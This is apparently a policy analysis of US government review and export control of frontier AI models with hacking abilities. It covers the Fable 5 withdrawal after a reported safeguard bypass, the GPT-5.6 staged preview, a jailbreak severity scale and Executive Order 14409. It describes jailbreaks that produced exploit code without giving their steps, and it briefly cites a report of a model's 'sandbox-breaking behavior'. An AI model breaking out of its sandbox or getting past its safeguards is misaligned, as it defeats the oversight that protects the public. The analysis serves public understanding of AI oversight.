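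OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly. It rated Sol below the "critical" level for hacking in its internal safety rules because, in tests, Sol found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but didn't build a complete working attack on its own. But OpenAI added that no test could capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Human testers were also still trying to break the safeguards, work that Roytburg and Nolan reported would take another two weeks. So OpenAI might have delayed the full launch somewhat even if nobody had asked it to.

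According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had been involved. Quartz reported that he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. If OpenAI changed the safeguards because of these concerns, it would be the clearest known case of an American government test improving a model before its general release. But Altman didn't identify the concerns, so outsiders can't judge whether they were serious.

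OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It had planned to add preview customers in the second week, including some abroad, and on 8 July it announced that it was expanding preview access globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. It is unclear whether officials also approved these later customers.

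Thirteen days is very little time to repair software. After Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for eight weeks, Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI gave its approved partners versions with looser safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so some of them were probably doing security work, but it wouldn't reveal even what kinds of organisations they were. It described the preview partly as a way to find out whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate users. The GPT-5.6 preview therefore looks more like a trial run, with time for CAISI to finish its tests, than a real head start for defenders.

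### Later launches

Government approval of customers doesn't appear in the accounts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches from September to November, although government testing does.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the obvious candidate for a government-approved list of first users, because it was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking. OpenAI submitted it to the US government for review before the launch. When Forlini asked what the review involved, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "standard testing process" and declined to give details (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

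The first customers were a limited set of businesses, including members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the plan for advanced hacking work as the company's own. A small group of testers would get access first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the US government was among the first testers of the full version. That would make it a user of the model, which is different from choosing the other users.

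An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was "a very large model" and that, besides serving safety, the limited release would give the company time to add computing capacity. A staged release alone is therefore weak evidence of a company's caution or a government's influence.

OpenAI had also become more precise about which abilities it withheld. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks. The Daybreak version allows common defensive work but won't write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. The public version was also harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A company that can reliably separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest has less need to delay the model's public release.

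Google's Gemini 4 Argon also appeared in September. Google's agreement with CAISI covers testing and doesn't settle who gets a model first.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction as OpenAI. On 6 October it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply. The programme has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of them. On 9 November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass verification, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, without going through the cyber programme.

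Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI and two private groups, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. It names no American agency, but this is weak evidence that none took part, because the American testing agency had stopped publishing its work by then. In September, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, spoke of working "very closely with the White House" to release models quickly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Her remark is too vague to show whether officials saw any list of customers.

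OpenAI released GPT-6.2 without a staged rollout. On 17 November it made two versions, Astra and Sol, available simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, in its coding tool Codex and to software developers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), which mentions no government role. UK AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out two weeks after the release.

In June, the White House asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, yet GPT-6.2 Astra, which did far better on UK AISI's Zero Energy range, went to paying customers on a single day. The public record doesn't show why. The public version of Astra may have had better safeguards, or officials may have reviewed the model in private and been satisfied. They may also have been less worried than in June, when they were still building a review process.

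### Who gets protected first

In June, when Glasswing had about 200 organisations, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced hacking tools to defend themselves. No office could review that many customers one at a time. Both companies now check applicants against set requirements, which works better for large numbers, but whoever writes the requirements still decides who gets protection first.

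Anthropic has published a rough criterion for choosing partners. It estimated that, for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This favours companies that make widely used software over the organisations that use it. A single hospital could never qualify, but a firm that makes software for thousands of hospitals might, and one fix from that firm would protect every hospital that installed it. This is a sensible way to reduce total damage, but it does little for a hospital that depends on old equipment from a supplier that isn't a partner.

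Anthropic acknowledged that healthcare, power and water had been poorly represented in its first group, and those sectors had to wait eight weeks for the expansion. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven named partners. Other banks could reasonably object that a competitor could find its weaknesses before they could find theirs.

Small organisations face a further obstacle because Anthropic requires each new partner to meet its security standards before getting access, which tends to exclude those with the weakest defences. But a utility that can't protect its own passwords can't be trusted to secure a powerful hacking tool. According to the blog post on Astra, members of a Discord group got into Mythos by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. Carlson argued that some organisations weren't yet ready for the models' full capabilities and should work up to them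 gradually.

OpenAI presents its tiered access as a way to reach more of these organisations. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, gave local water utilities as an example, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in credits to Daybreak participants, partly to help government agencies and utilities, SiliconANGLE reported. A week later it announced a deal with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. The deal includes more support for state, local and tribal cyber defenders. Credits help only organisations that have someone who can act on what the model finds, and many small utilities may not.

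Another problem is that early access can favour some firms over their rivals. Google and Microsoft both compete with Anthropic in AI, yet Anthropic let them into Glasswing, presumably because so much of the world runs on their software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so their inclusion gave them an advantage over security firms that had to wait. A firm that Anthropic turns down can try another developer, but a government refusal could apply to other developers' models too. The situation on 26 June was close to this, when OpenAI opened its best model to about 20 approved organisations and the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American ones.

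Foreign organisations waited longer in the GPT-5.6 preview because OpenAI planned to add international partners only in the second week. The delay was short, but companies abroad also maintain software that American networks depend on, so a US government list that omits them could leave flaws unfixed in the government's own systems. Anthropic's June expansion handled this better by including organisations outside the United States.

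Officials have knowledge that companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know which pipelines or hospitals foreign hackers are studying, and they have less reason than a company to favour the company's biggest customers. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said in April that the company hoped government departments would help it decide which uses were most important. OpenAI objected two months later, when the government's role changed from advising on priorities to approving individual customers.

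The government also has its own interests in the choice of first users. The NSA both defends American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it can no longer use a flaw once a trusted partner repairs it. No public evidence suggests that this conflict has influenced who was chosen, but it is a good reason not to leave the selection to a security agency alone.

Organisations left out of the GPT-5.6 preview had no published criteria to consult and no one to appeal to. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics fear such a system gives officials unchecked power to discriminate between companies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told them that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. In Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression,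 a free-speech group, complained that a few people were gaining control of a powerful technology without democratic accountability. An excluded company wouldn't know whether OpenAI or an official had left it out, so it would struggle to find a decision to challenge in court.

The company-run programmes are easier to deal with because applicants know who is judging their applications. They aren't neutral, though, because the company also sells the product. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run work on this scale.

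There is a fair argument for keeping the names secret, since a list of everyone who has a loosely guarded model would be useful to thieves. But Anthropic named eleven of its partners in April, and even without naming anyone, a government could publish its criteria, the number of organisations it had turned down and a way to ask for reconsideration.

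## The withdrawal order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public. Its filters passed risky questions about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

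The government knew that Fable 5 was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had given officials the launch date several times and heard no objection. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested the model and approved its release. Both claims come from Anthropic's side, but CEPA, a think tank, also reports that American and British officials reviewed Fable 5 before the launch, though a review does not imply approval.

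### From launch to shutdown

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another subject. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), he mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. Amazon had already reported its researchers' finding to Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. At least five other companies, which Axios didn't name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

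Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. Anthropic's executives replied that the bypass was simple and that other models could produce the same results. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

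Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it also cut off its American customers, whom the order didn't cover.

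### How one letter can bind one company

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a foreign recipient. Most American goods don't need one. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence when an item is on a control list, or when officials are worried about its recipient or its use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

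Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export, called a deemed export. If a company in California gives either to a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa, for example, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but many employees of AI companies are neither. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control of this kind could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

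BIS can also privately inform a company by letter that certain transactions now need a licence. This "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or ask for public comment first. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular buyers, while Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

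Early accounts disagreed about the legal basis because the letter was still secret. Just Security, for example, described a power to control exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) agree that Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

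The order fits neither ground well. The regulation is aimed at military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including civilians in countries not on the list. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its worry about foreign spies, but the firm knows of no precedent for extending such a finding to every foreigner.

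On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing "is informed" letters with ordinary licence applications, which other departments review. His testimony doesn't settle whether the act's section on emerging technology has requirements of its own.

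### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The hardest legal question is whether a person who prompts Fable 5 receives an export. The user gets an answer, not the model's weights. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

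One possible answer for Commerce is that access gradually gives the technology away through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the rules on deemed exports exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

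Commerce could also argue that the model's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for building attack tools. This is the better argument because an answer clearly reaches the user. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, while Lutnick restricted the models themselves, even for harmless tasks such as help with a spreadsheet.

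The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology. The Biden administration put weights under export control in January 2025, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, later told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view is more persuasive now that the text is known. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*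 (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court probably had little reason to rule on that argument.

### The evidence on Fable 5's safeguards

Amazon's report isn't public, so outsiders have only descriptions of it. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". It isn't clear that the five other companies found anything themselves, because Axios reports only that they called officials. Anthropic believed the government had seen evidence of just one bypass.

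Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

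Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also read the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the AI the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, so she wasn't neutral. But officials also had the report and could have named an expert who interpreted it differently.

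The comparison with weaker models is Anthropic's best evidence, because anyone with the report can repeat it. If the comparison is right, an attacker who used the bypass as Amazon did would have gained nothing new. But it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and an attacker might have used the same bypass to ask for something that only a Mythos-level model could do. Anthropic says the bypass didn't unlock any such ability, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

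Officials also replied to the point about weaker models. One told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they hadn't reached the level that Mythos set. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards is more serious than the same gap in a weaker model, even if the first few results look alike. This is the government's best argument because it doesn't depend on whether Amazon's examples were impressive.

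Anthropic's own rules also weaken the claim that the finding was minor. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's filters should stop, which included exploit development among the high-risk activities, and wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. A short demonstration, or "proof of concept", is much less than a finished attack, and security teams use such code to understand and repair flaws, but what Fable 5 had written was close to what its filters were supposed to catch.

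UK AISI's work on Fable 5 gives more reason for concern than the known parts of Amazon's report. In a brief initial test, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's statement of 12 June correctly noted that no tester had found such a jailbreak, but didn't mention this progress. According to Anthropic, there was still no universal jailbreak by 30 June. The institute's testers are unusually skilled, so their partial success doesn't mean that criminals were close to matching it.

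CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's testers thought well of safeguards whose failure the Commerce secretary had treated as an emergency. But CAISI published nothing that confirms the remark or gives its context, and the researchers may have meant only that Fable's safeguards were strong compared with those of other models. When a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI but reported no results. Both sides therefore rely on CAISI's authority in ways the public can't check.

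### The charge of recklessness

Much of the officials' case concerned Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Several of Fox Business's sources said that officials had also told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of Trump's new executive order on AI.

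A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, that the first call contained no details, and that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two sides contradict each other on whether Anthropic refused. But even if officials did offer it the choice to "fix or pull" the model, pulling it was the only real option, because nobody can train and test a new filter within the 90-minute deadline.

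Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while it found out what the government knew. The officials' irritation is easier to understand given that the company had warned in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. In June, when told of a gap in the safeguards meant to make the same class of model safe, it argued that the gap was unimportant. It may well have been right, but officials had reason to be uneasy because they had no independent test results.

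Officials were already suspicious. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The firm named in other press reports denied any link with China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

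This history helps to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards, but Mythos 5 lacked many of those safeguards by design and only selected partners could use it, so the bypass is not evidence about whether Mythos 5 was safe in their hands. A fear that a partner might pass access to a foreign power would better explain why the order included Mythos 5, and would also fit the regulation Lutnick cited. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", which is more believable if the NSA had been asking for controls for some time. Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, but Lutnick cited no such incident in his letter.

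Some critics suspect that the order was a punishment. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over its refusal to let the military use its models without certain limits, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. This shows hostility inside the government, but Amazon's report and the NSA's concerns were unrelated to the military dispute. Later in June the White House also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with it, to limit the GPT-5.6 preview. This was a request rather than an order, but it shows that the administration was worried about more than one company.

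### The terms of return

Talks began the same weekend and had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such safeguards.

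Lutnick eased the controls in stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence, and could let its own foreign employees use it. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement until 30 June, when a third letter removed it for both models. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

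The main technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against a new one. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block more innocent requests during ordinary programming work.

The third letter came with conditions. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks these promises or if circumstances change, so Anthropic could lose its models again even if it keeps every promise.

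In its post of 30 June, Anthropic made four commitments of its own:

1. It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
2. It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump's June order set up.
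3. It will create teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Early access probably wouldn't have prevented the June crisis, because the government had already examined Fable 5 before the launch. The second commitment deals more directly with what went wrong. Officials learned of the bypass from a customer's chief executive, then had to negotiate with a developer that disagreed about how serious it was. Early notice from Anthropic, with the comparison to weaker models attached, might have made that Friday calmer. All four commitments are promises by the company, which named no penalty for breaking them, though Lutnick had reserved the right to impose one.

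### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July. The scale scores each finding on four questions.

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
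| Breadth: how many tasks or targets does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work separates the technique from a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

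The total score determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

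In the June case, the scale would give Amazon's finding the lowest level if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had helped write the scale, which supports its side of the dispute. Measuring harm against existing tools is still sensible, but the result depends heavily on who makes the comparison, because a developer can usually find another model that does something similar. The baseline also rises as models improve, so an ability that would have alarmed officials in 2025 could score zero in 2027 only because several companies had released it.

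The scale also doesn't set a level at which a model should come offline. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model.

### What finding should justify a recall

A government needs a stronger reason to force a model's withdrawal than the existence of a jailbreak, since testers find jailbreaks in every model. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company has an interest in saying so, but the argument holds if no developer can build perfect safeguards.

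The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares jailbreaks to the flaws that developers routinely patch in all software. The comparison works well for hosted models, which are easy to patch. But an ordinary bug mainly endangers a program's users, while a gap in a model's safeguards can endanger people who don't use it. Those people have some claim to a say, through their government, in how long the gap stays open.

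A recall therefore adds protection only if the bypassed model lets an attacker do something that existing tools don't. The public evidence suggests that Amazon did not find such a capability, though the officials may have seen more than they disclosed.

If the gap is serious, officials should ask how quickly the developer can close it and whether a smaller measure would be enough until then. Fable 5 could already pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could perhaps have tightened its filters within a day or so to send nearly all security questions to the older model, and refined the filters later. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

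Officials can't always wait for full evidence. On 12 June they had a worrying report about a powerful model already in public use, and a short pause with a fixed end would have been defensible. For example, Commerce could have been required to show within a week that the bypass gave attackers something new, or else let the model return. Lutnick's order instead ran "until further notice", and the four House members had to ask him what criteria he would use to lift it.

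Officials should consider a developer's conduct when it affects the danger. If a company refuses to fix a serious gap, the public stays exposed and officials have good reason to step in. But some of the complaints about Anthropic concerned its tone and confidence, which don't make a bypass more useful to an attacker.

A mistaken recall also does harm. The shutdown cut off allied governments and the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, while loose ones let technology leak to rivals. He also thinks no technical fix is permanent. If he is right, a government that demands a foolproof safeguard before ending a recall would have to keep the recall in place indefinitely.

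In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "least answerable" tool the administration had. Commerce could answer part of this criticism by publishing the finding behind the order, without the technical details that would help an attacker. When Kessler testified in July, more than two weeks after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, he defended the government's assessment but didn't describe its findings.

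## Whether the American voluntary review can be refused

On paper, an American developer can refuse the review. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show their strongest models to the government before release and sets no penalty for declining. Events that month made the review seem less voluntary. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

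### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets the rules on frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 60 days to build a test that identifies the models of concern and a framework through which developers can submit them. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the offices they must consult.

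Clause (a) requires officials to develop and maintain a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning hacking ability, and to set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will be covered, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies write standards.

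The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside clause (a). CAISI could still examine such a model under its separate agreements with the five leading American developers, but the order would not call for the company to hand it over.

Clause (b) lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the framework, so all three are optional. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants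 NIST to publish some, based on what each organisation does.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although people often describe them as a period before public release, which may come much later. A developer that skips the partner stage and releases straight to the public has no such day, so the clause doesn't settle when its 30 days would run. Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, no pass mark and no procedure for cases where the reviewers find something alarming.

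Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cite this clause as proof that the review is voluntary, but it only stops them from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to government departments. The June controls on Anthropic's models required a licence without conflicting with clause (c), because Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

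Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. If an official used section 3 to require companies to get permission, a company couldn't sue under clause (c) alone and would need to find another law that the official had broken.

### A developer that joins

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to security partners on 31 March 2027 and to the public on 21 April. In January, while the model is still in training, the developer asks the government whether it is covered. Officials run the classified benchmark, and in mid-February the NSA's director decides that the model is above the threshold, though the developer may never learn by how much.

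The company gives the government the model on Monday 1 March, 30 days before its partners are due to get it on 31 March. Officials test it during March and discuss the list of partners with the company. If the company proposes 40 organisations and officials object to three of them, the order doesn't specify whose decision stands. The partners get the model on 31 March even if the tests aren't finished, because the order gives officials no way to extend the period. The public gets it on 21 April, 51 days after the government did.

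The developer could decline to ask in January, refuse access in March, keep the three partners that officials dislike, or launch on 31 March over their objections. The order attaches no consequence to any of these choices.

A company might have good reasons to refuse. The government would hold sensitive details of its model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that concentrating such details in federal systems gives attackers a target. Reviewers may also ask probing questions about the model's design and training data. A foreign developer would have to explain to its own government why it was showing its best model to an American signals-intelligence agency. In return for taking part, a company gets closer cooperation on security and, presumably, some goodwill.

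### The framework of August 2026

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete but wouldn't say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the next day officials presented the text to a larger group of companies. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that saw the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The companies couldn't take the document with them. Axios reported in September that officials had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were working largely from memory.

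The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were at the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either term, and one source summed up the definition as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". The order's test, by contrast, covers only hacking. The two tests could be consistent if officials use the NSA's benchmark to decide what counts as a national security risk. Otherwise they have widened the review to other dangers, such as biological weapons, without announcing it.

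Sources also described how the review is supposed to work:

- Developers submit a version as close as possible to the one they will release, rather than an early one.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, instead of a single office.
- The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
- "Employees" have limited access to the model during the 30 days.

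It isn't clear whose employees the last rule restricts. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took it to mean the developer's own staff. That would make joining very burdensome, because developers use their unreleased models heavily for coding and research. The rule more likely restricts government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, and the logs would serve the same purpose.

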